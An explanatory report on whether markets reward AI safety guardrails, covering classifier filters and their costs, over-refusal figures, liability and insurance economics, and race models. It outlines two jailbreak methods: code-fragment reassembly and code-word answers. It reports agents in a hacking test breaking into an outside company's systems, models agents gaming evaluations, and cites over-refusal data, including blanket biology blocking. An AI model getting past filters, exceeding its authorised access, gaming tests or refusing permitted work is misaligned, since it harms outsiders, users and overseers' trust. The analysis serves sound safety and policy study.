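# Market incentives for AI safety guardrails and the lack of standardised safety benchmarks

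## What are safety guardrails and safety benchmarks, and what do they cost?

An AI safety guardrail, or safeguard, is a measure that keeps an AI model from causing harm or helping a person cause it. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, or its maker may sell it only to vetted security firms. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare how safely models behave or how well their guardrails work. The companies that train general-purpose models, here called developers, mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on each. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

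Critics of this arrangement argue that competition rewards developers much more for their models' capabilities than for their safety, so guardrails get too little money. They also argue that without common tests nobody can tell which of two models is safer, so a developer that spends more on safety gets little credit for it. These claims support each other, but either could be true without the other. For example, customers could ignore safety even if excellent tests existed.

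### How guardrails handle a risky request

Refusal training is the first obstacle for a user who asks a model how to alter a virus so that it spreads more easily between people. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining such requests, and the model will usually refuse a plainly worded one. The training is imperfect, though. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model refused 59% of a set of requests meant to trick models into helping with hacking, while its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%.

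A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of them. An attacker can scatter fragments of a question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble them, or can have the model write its answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. These disguises can make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science when asked normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks.

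A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system that reads the traffic between user and model to catch the disguised version. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, a simple classifier called a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals while the model is writing. If that score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the question and so has a better chance of identifying the "flavorings". The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and stops the answer if the total is high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

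A filter can also send a request to a weaker model instead of blocking the answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The virus question would then go to a model that is less capable in biology and has its own refusal training.

Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter misses because the filter checks only one exchange at a time. Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks that a user spreads over many requests. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

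A vaccine researcher might have a good reason to ask the same question, and developers handle such cases with access limits. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong filters, for everybody, and Mythos, with looser ones, for organisations that apply and pass a check. The November 2026 version keeps this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cost $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, so customers see no separate charge for guardrails.

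### What guardrails cost a developer

The best figures are for the cost of computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first generation of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic, and gives a refusal rate of 0.05%.

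Anthropic reduced the computation in two steps. It first had a small filter screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger filter. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this brought computation down to about 28% of what the older design used. Anthropic then replaced the small filter with the probe, which cut the remaining computation about eightfold because the probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. The probe itself needs about 2 × L × d operations per token, where L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of each layer. For a mid-sized open model with 46 layers of width 4,096, that is about 377,000 operations. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

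Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system, all aimed at weapons of mass destruction:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
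| Two-stage filter without probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in the amount of computation is large and credible. The drop in false refusals is smaller than the 87% Anthropic advertises. That figure compares 0.05% of queries with the 0.38% of 2025, but the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, refused only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage filter did. The 0.05% counts every flagged query, including any that were flagged correctly, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower. The robustness column is based on very few events. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the single filter, which is hardly enough to rank them.

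The 1% figure applies only to guardrails against a narrow band of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader protection takes more compute. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools for a customer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this has a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a number.

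For ordinary users, the main drawback of guardrails is over-refusal, which Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% across 21 models. Rates can be even higher in biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 times on the harmless tier of *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biological research prompts.

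Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, in effect accepting over-refusal to avoid a delay. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while its researchers built a more precise filter. Across all subjects, the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions. Still, Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes users' requests among models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. By September, Anthropic had cut them by about 85% for elementary biology and medical questions, and by about 60% per session for cybersecurity in its coding tool. But it deliberately kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1 and said its filters would continue to block some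 harmless uses.

Guardrails also lower the scores that developers advertise. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable's stricter filters probably lower its score on that test by about five points.

Making a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Anthropic reported that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Across different models, however, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Some developers block harmful requests with fewer mistaken refusals than others do, and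 research on more precise filters is one way to achieve this.

OpenAI was more open about delays. In the summer of 2026, agents running one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on August 28. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI also warned that Astra's checks can slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, but it published no figure for the average delay.

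Staffing figures are even scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that their final system, a single filter system for one family of risks, underwent 1,736 hours of attack testing, most of a working year for one person. Their paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic.

### Whom the safety protects

For an argument about markets, it matters more who a guardrail protects than how it works. Some guardrails protect the customer. A model that invents a legal citation or deletes the wrong folder hurts the person paying for it, who can complain or switch to another product.

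When a customer misuses an AI system to run a scam, the customer and the developer both benefit, while a stranger loses her savings. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. Catastrophic harm, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that its operators can no longer control, would also affect the developer and its customers, but they would bear only a small part of it, and no company could compensate everyone else.

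Bengio and colleagues sort risks by cause instead, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. They count both unreliable answers and loss of control as malfunctions, but the incentives to prevent the two differ a good deal, because customers notice a wrong answer quickly and may never notice a rising chance of losing control. The categories in the economic division also overlap. A biological attack is both misuse and a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a malfunction whose victim was an outsider.

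Competition does not always erode safety. Car makers advertise crash protection, and parents pay extra for safer baby products. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, accepts this and defines the safety that competition neglects more narrowly, as the part that does not also help the developer win on performance. Reducing invented citations does not count, because customers want that anyway. A filter against bioweapons counts almost entirely, since an ordinary buyer gets nothing from it except an occasional refusal. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions counts partly, because it protects other people's files as well as the customer's.

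Dafoe's definition resolves the car example, but if safety means whatever competition fails to reward, then competition fails to reward it by definition. Evidence can still settle how large this residual is and whether stronger competition makes developers spend less on it. The size of the residual can also change. For example, if a court makes a developer pay damages to a scam victim, the developer has a selfish reason to prevent the next scam. Buyers can reward only what they can see, so an improvement that nobody measures stays in the residual even if customers would have paid for it.

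### Evaluation, benchmark, standard and audit

People often use these four words interchangeably, but OpenAI's figure of 91.5% helps to show how they differ. An evaluation is any test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In OpenAI's evaluation, the company picked the requests, scored the answers and reported results for two of its own models. The results show that Astra did better than its predecessor, but not how Claude or Google's Gemini would have done.

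The same test would become a safety benchmark if OpenAI kept the requests and scoring rule fixed and testers ran them on several developers' models. But material from a fixed test can leak into a model's training and inflate its score. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking ability, OpenAI worried that this had happened and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed security flaws.

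A standard is a published specification, agreed by a recognised body, of how to test or what level to reach. It may be voluntary or legally required. A standard for jailbreak resistance could specify how many attempts attackers get, whether the filters are on during the test, and perhaps what refusal rate is good enough. The 91.5% figure does not establish any of these. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. That system could contribute to a standard, but a recognised body would need to adopt it.

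In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria. An auditor of OpenAI's 91.5% result would check whether the company ran the test as reported and whether the model it tested is the one on sale. Without a standard, the auditor can hold the company to little except its own promises. Auditors may need standards too. In September 2026, OpenAI backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

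Before the launch of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's cybersecurity filters by attacking them. This was an evaluation rather than an audit, because the institute was looking for weaknesses and had no agreed pass mark to apply. In a brief first session, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. A report that nobody got through a model's filters is therefore hard to trust without knowing who tried.

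## Why would a developer spend too little on safety even without rivals?

A filter against bioweapons mostly protects people who will never buy the model. Economists have a standard way of working out how much a firm will spend on that kind of protection, even if it has no competitors. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *liability for accidents* (2008) sets out a version in which the firm and the people it may harm are strangers with no contract, such as a polluting firm and nearby residents. The residents can't reward the firm for being careful or take their business elsewhere.

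The firm picks an amount e to spend on safety. An accident happens with probability p(e), which falls as e rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm minimises e + p(e)L, where L is the loss it would bear, while society would prefer to minimise e + p(e)H, where H is the total harm to everyone.

Suppose the chance of an accident is p(e) = 0.1/(1 + e), where e is the firm's safety spending in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing then has a 10% chance of an accident. If an accident would do H = $1,000 billion of harm and the firm would bear L = $160 billion of it, the firm's expected cost in billions is e + 16/(1 + e). The firm stops spending when another dollar saves it only a dollar of expected loss, which happens when (1 + e)² = 16. So it spends $3 billion and leaves a 2.5% risk. If the firm bore all the harm, the condition would be (1 + e)² = 100,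 and it would spend $9 billion, the best amount for society, leaving a 1% risk. Safety spending and expected harm add up to $28 billion under the firm's choice and $19 billion under the better one.

Spending only $3 billion on safety is in the firm's own financial interest. Another $1 billion would cut the risk from 2.5% to 2%, which is worth $5 billion to everyone together but only $0.8 billion to the firm. Spending $9 billion would raise the firm's own expected cost from $7 billion to $10.6 billion, while reducing other people's expected losses from $21 billion to $8.4 billion.

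The result depends heavily on how far L falls short of H:

| Loss the firm would bear ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Accident risk | Total expected cost to society ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 40 | 1 | 5% | 51 |
| 160 | 3 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 640 | 7 | 1.25% | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |

A firm that would bear 64% of the harm comes close to the best outcome for society, but one that would bear only 1% spends nothing on safety.

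These numbers are invented, and real guardrails often come as separate measures with separate prices rather than along a smooth curve. A firm buys a measure if it costs less than the reduction in risk times L, while society benefits if it costs less than the reduction in risk times H. With L at 16% of H, the firm neglects only measures that cost between 16% and 100% of their value to society. A cheap measure can easily be worth buying for the firm, and the weapons filter that adds roughly 1% to Anthropic's computing costs may be an example. Delaying a launch by months is much more likely to cost the firm more than it gains.

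L can also exceed H, in which case the same formula predicts too much caution. For example, a rude chatbot reply that spreads on social media may harm the developer more than anybody else.

### Why the developer bears only part of the harm

Even without rivals, a developer spends too little on safety partly because some of the harm its products cause falls on other people, which economists call an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which was early in applying this idea to AI, gives the example of pedestrians injured by a self-driving car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to the victims of non-consensual intimate images made with AI, and calls their uncounted losses a typical market failure.

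Harm to outsiders need not lower L if courts make the developer pay for it. But the victim first has to show who caused the harm, and Bengio and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If victims could prove their case in only one out of four accidents, a developer that owed the full $1,000 billion for each proven case would pay an average of $250 billion per accident. Proof is harder than usual with AI because a harmful output may result from choices by the developer, the company that built an application, the business that deployed it and the user, and because much of the information about how the developer managed the risk is not public. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

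They also apply the argument to resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand an AI-related disaster, for example by screening DNA orders or stockpiling medicines. The benefits are spread so widely that nobody has much reason to pay for them. As evidence, they cite how small known spending is relative to investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience. A small budget is also weak evidence of underspending without an estimate of how much harm the next dollar would prevent.

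Direct evidence on developers' safety budgets is also thin. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted a lack of studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and findings from other fields. It also said that lost trust and a damaged reputation might outweigh the short-term pressure to cut corners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to prioritise safety research more or much more, and treats this as a sign of systemic underinvestment. The survey doesn't show how far any company's spending falls below the best level, because it measured views on society's priorities.

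### How bankruptcy limits what a firm can lose

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) adds this limit to the accident model. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, and so treats the accident like one that does $30,000 of damage. In the model, a firm whose assets are low enough takes no care, and above that point its care rises with its assets. The table shows the same pattern if L is everything the firm owns.

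Stricter law achieves little when a firm's assets are less than the damages it would owe. If the firm in the example has $160 billion, it will spend $3 billion on safety whether a court would order it to pay $400 billion or the full $1,000 billion.

Limited assets also lead firms to do dangerous things they shouldn't do at all. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its own expected penalty is so small. The same can happen with a model launch. In the example, safety spending and expected losses cost the firm $7 billion, so it would launch a product that earned it $12 billion. If those earnings were the product's whole benefit, the launch would cost society $28 billion for a benefit of $12 billion. Even with the right amount of safety spending, the cost would be $19 billion, so the product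 should not be launched.

The liability rule also affects how much a firm spends on safety. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so meeting that standard removes its liability entirely. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive can produce the right level of care from a firm that couldn't pay for all the harm. If the law required $9 billion of safety spending in the example, a firm with more than $250 billion in assets would comply, whereas under strict liability a firm with $250 billion would spend only $4 billion. A firm with $160 billion would still spend too little, because spending $3 billion and risking ruin would cost it $7 billion on average, less than the $9 billion cost of complying.

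Negligence liability is difficult to apply to AI while nobody has agreed on tests or required safety levels, because a court has to know what proper care is. Also, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it may launch products whose total cost exceeds their benefit.

Firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for could in principle insure against it, but they have little reason to. Shavell points out that the person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. This is an argument for making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines that rule alongside rules that bar firms with too few assets. Either rule can improve decisions, but both can also shut out poorer firms whose activity would have been worthwhile.

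Compulsory insurance also works well only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In the example, an insurer that could observe safety spending would tie the premium to it, and a fully insured firm would spend $9 billion. If the insurer couldn't observe it, the firm would have no financial reason to spend anything. The risk would return to 10%, and a fair premium would be $100 billion, assuming the firm stayed in business at that price.

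*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more hopeful about AI, and argues that insurers would enforce higher minimum protections against catastrophe. It also argues that young AI companies probably have to worry about survival despite their high valuations, and that this pushes their care against rare disasters further below the efficient level. That fits Shavell's logic, since a company that may run out of money anyway has less to lose from a disaster. The proposal's weak point is that insurers may not be able to judge an AI developer's care well enough.

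### One developer and many deployers

The accident model has a single firm, but many developers sell access to other companies, which build products on the developer's AI and deal with the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how developers and these companies divide the work of making a product safe. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, while the developer pays nothing directly.

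The game has four stages. First, the developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over an access fee. Next, each deployer decides how much of its own safety data to add. Finally, the deployers choose how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

A deployer's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the developer has, k is the amount the deployer has, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the avoidable cost of accidents, which shrinks as data accumulates, in line with the scaling laws found for other kinds of training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data helps a particular business less than its own data does. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth about 100 of the travel agency's own.

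Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with the deployers. Each deployer has a target amount of effective safety data, (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of an additional example and A measures how much the deployer's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The deployer pays for whatever part of that target the developer hasn't already supplied. This is the accident model with A in place of L. Whether deployers spend too much or too little depends on how their A compares with the A of whoever is judging.

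Competition makes a deployer's A larger than the industry's. A safer chatbot lowers a travel agency's costs, so the agency sells more trips, including some that other agencies would have sold. It counts those extra sales as a gain, but the ones taken from other agencies only move between firms in the industry. Deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of all the companies, including the developer. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, the formulas give a target about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit.

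"Overinvestment" here doesn't mean that the public gets too much safety. Tsoy also calculates market welfare, which adds the benefit that consumers get from their purchases. With the same numbers, deployers aim about 3% below the level that is best for market welfare. If the products are more alike, at 0.8, they aim about 9% above it. But market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it can raise or lower the best level. More safety data means fewer accidents per sale, but it also makes the product cheaper to supply, so people use it more. If much of the harm is a kind that data can't prevent, the extra use can cause more harm than the data prevents.

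The developer's position is weaker because it earns money from safety only through the access fee. It pays for the data before negotiating that fee, and bargaining gives it only a share of what the data is worth to each deployer. Suppose that share is half, the developer charges a flat subscription, and ρ is again 0.5. As long as the deployers are still adding data of their own, the developer collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Deployers would gain as a group by paying it to collect more, but each one negotiates alone, so they don't make that payment.

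This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. While deployers are still adding safety data to reach their own target, extra data from the developer mainly saves them money, because they would otherwise each do the same work separately. Safety suffers when an ideal developer would exceed the deployers' target and the actual developer doesn't. The developer may also not underinvest at all, because strong competition makes deployers value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and the developer receives part of that inflated value through the fee.

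Minimum safety rules never reduce safety in this model. A rule for deployers has no effect if it is below their safety target. If it is above the target, deployers have to do more, and the developer does at least as much as before. A rule for the developer raises the developer's investment in safety. While deployers are still adding safety measures of their own, a moderate rule for the developer also raises industry profit, because it makes the developer supply the safety that deployers wanted but couldn't arrange. If either rule is too strict, deployers may give up on AI or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly.

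In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a similar chain of one developer and one deployer and found that a weak rule for the deployer alone can make the product less safe than no rule. In a small version of their game, revenue is 2 per unit of safety, split equally, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety reaches 1.0 and each side earns 0.75. If a rule requires the deployer to deliver at least 0.9, the developer can add nothing, because the deployer must make up the difference. Safety then falls to 0.9, the developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the deployer's drops to 0.09.

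Safety rules that bind both sides fix the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.6 and the final product must reach 1.2, each side adds 0.6 and earns 0.84, more than either earned without regulation. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device because each side would be willing to do more if it could rely on the other.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and its treatment of bargaining and competition. The timing of the bargaining probably explains much of it. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the two sides agree on revenue shares before either invests, so the developer gets nothing for saving the deployer money. In Tsoy's game, they set the fee afterwards, so the developer can charge for the savings even when a rule sets the final level of safety. A regulator would therefore want to know how contracts between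 developers and deployers work before writing a rule for deployers alone.

Tsoy's results cover frequent, fairly small failures such as toxic replies and bad advice. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, as it must, because its mathematics applies only to accidents common enough for their rate to follow a scaling law. Nobody can fit such a curve to engineered epidemics that haven't happened. The approximations also require the avoidable cost of accidents to be small relative to the value of the market. The deployer's incentive depends only on its own costs, so harm to strangers counts only to the extent that the firm is fined or loses reputation.

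The model also leaves out bankruptcy. In it, moving existing liability from deployers to the developer doesn't change investment, because the developer charges higher fees to cover the damages. This result holds only if both could pay them. Moving liability from a startup with almost no assets to a rich developer would change how much the liable party stands to lose and, by Shavell's reasoning, how much care it takes.

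### When AI agents waste their owners' resources

Some safety failures immediately cost an AI agent's owner money. An agent that spends its time gaming a test is not doing the work its owner pays for, so one might expect markets to correct such failures on their own. Pinter (2026) examines how far markets can do this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements.

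Pinter models an economy of many small firms that combine workers with AI. Each firm's agent divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without solving the problem behind them. Pinter assumes that the agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task, and that the owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The more capacity agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a shared loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an agent's unauthorised actions reaching outside the firm that runs it.

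Market prices limit diversion. When software agents everywhere divert capacity, firms' engineers have less AI capacity left to work with, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer capacity make each remaining unit more profitable. Since profit is part of an agent's objective, the agent gives up more by diverting the next unit. If agents' objectives give the unauthorised task little enough weight, no agent diverts anything, even though those objectives are still partly wrong.

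The threat of a common loss increases diversion. A loss would take away profit but leave the agent's score untouched, so the more likely a loss becomes, the less useful work is worth to the agent relative to its score. The added diversion then makes a loss still more likely. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle with about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity diverted. Each level is self-consistent because agents that expect the corresponding risk divert just enough to produce it. If the weight on the unauthorised score rises by about a fifth, only the high-diversion outcome remains.

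In this example, even 3% diversion is dangerous, because Pinter's risk formula gives a roughly 14% chance that almost all output is lost. Through prices, a firm bears the cost of the useful work that diversion displaces, which can be small even when the damage to everyone else is enormous. A small firm also has almost no influence on the total risk. If it is one of 10,000 equal firms, it bears about a ten-thousandth of the common loss that its own agents make more likely, so L in the accident model is very close to zero.

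The discipline requires that the agent cares about profit, that AI and human labour complement each other, and that the number of workers is fixed, so wages must adjust. The feedback requires that the unauthorised score is less exposed to the common loss than profit is. If the loss would reduce both by the same proportion, the feedback disappears, but firms still ignore the risk they create for others. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, private and social interests would coincide.

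Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that a common loss has a probability of 0.1% to 1.3% a year. Each of the twelve answers gives a single outcome, and the feedback adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion largely comes from the values the language models supplied. The models also suggested 36 more specific scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

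In the basic version of the model, firms also install too much AI. When a firm decides how much capacity to buy, it ignores the added risk to others and the fact that expansion by all firms raises wages, which weakens the restraint on every agent. In Pinter's example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best. This result holds only if agents are already diverting something and the feedback is moderate. It can reverse when the economy has two sectors. If makers of consumer devices install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and more valuable, and software agents may return to useful work. In Pinter's two-sector example, a tax on AI capacity raises welfare if it is applied to one sector and lowers welfare if it is applied to the other.

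The extension closest to a decision about guardrails lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for fake success. Pinter finds that owners can buy too much verification, although the accident model would suggest that they buy too little. When every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which removes part of the benefit that each owner expected. Owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk. Common risk has the opposite effect, so whether they buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger. However, if firms moved a little of their chosen spending from new AI capacity to verification, welfare would rise. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output stays about the same while diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall.

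## Does competition make developers cut safety?

A developer that bears only part of the harm spends too little on safety even if it has no competitors. Rivals can give it another reason to cut corners, and this one applies even if a disaster would hurt nobody except the developers themselves. Suppose that two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each can work carefully or fast. If they choose the same pace, they split the market equally. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each fast developer adds an independent chance q of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. One developer's average payoff is then:

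| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 20(1 − q) |
| Developer is fast | 80(1 − q) | 50(1 − q)² |

If the rival is careful, a developer does better by going fast when 80(1 − q) > 50, which means q is below 0.375. If the rival is fast, a developer does better by going fast when 50(1 − q)² > 20(1 − q), which means q is below 0.6. So when q is below 0.375, each developer goes fast whatever the other does, and the only stable outcome is that both go fast. When q is above 0.6, each is careful whatever the other does. In between, each does best by copying the other, so there are two stable outcomes: both go fast or both are careful.

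If each developer that races has a 30% chance of causing a disaster (q = 0.3), both race and the chance of a disaster is 51%. Each has an expected payoff of 24.5, although each would get 50 if both were careful. A company that owned both developers would never race, because it would have no market share to gain. At q = 0.5, the two can settle on being careful and get 50 each. But if they are already racing, each expects 12.5, and a developer that slowed down alone would expect only 10.

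*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* lists five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together, and they correspond to parts of this game. Four concern payoffs: both developers do well if both are careful (50 each), both do badly if both race (24.5 each at q = 0.3), a developer gains little by racing alone (a rise from 50 to 56), and it loses little by being careful alone. The fourth is the main obstacle here, because a developer that is careful alone falls from 50 to 14. The fifth condition is trust, which matters most when q is between 0.375 and 0.6, because a developer then wants to be careful only if it expects the other to be careful too.

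### Knowing the competition

Formal work on this problem began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. After a disaster, every team gets 0. After a success, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

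In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1.

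If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader adjusts its safety to its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, which is very low when the lead is narrow.

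The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

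The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when teams know everybody's capability, but knowing only their own is more dangerous when skill matters little and teams don't much mind losing, as in the fourth row. More teams also usually mean more danger, except in the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

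### How many firms?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a new team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

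The model also has a critical number of firms, above which even the firm that achieves AGI first can expect to lose by it, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to go well, in which case the winner gains 100, or badly, in which case every firm loses 200. The winner loses 50 on average, but a firm that leaves the race to a rival loses 100 on average, because it faces the same catastrophe with no chance of the prize.

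Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but below that number, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded industry but do harm in a concentrated one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, or a cautious public project entering the race, can sometimes improve welfare.

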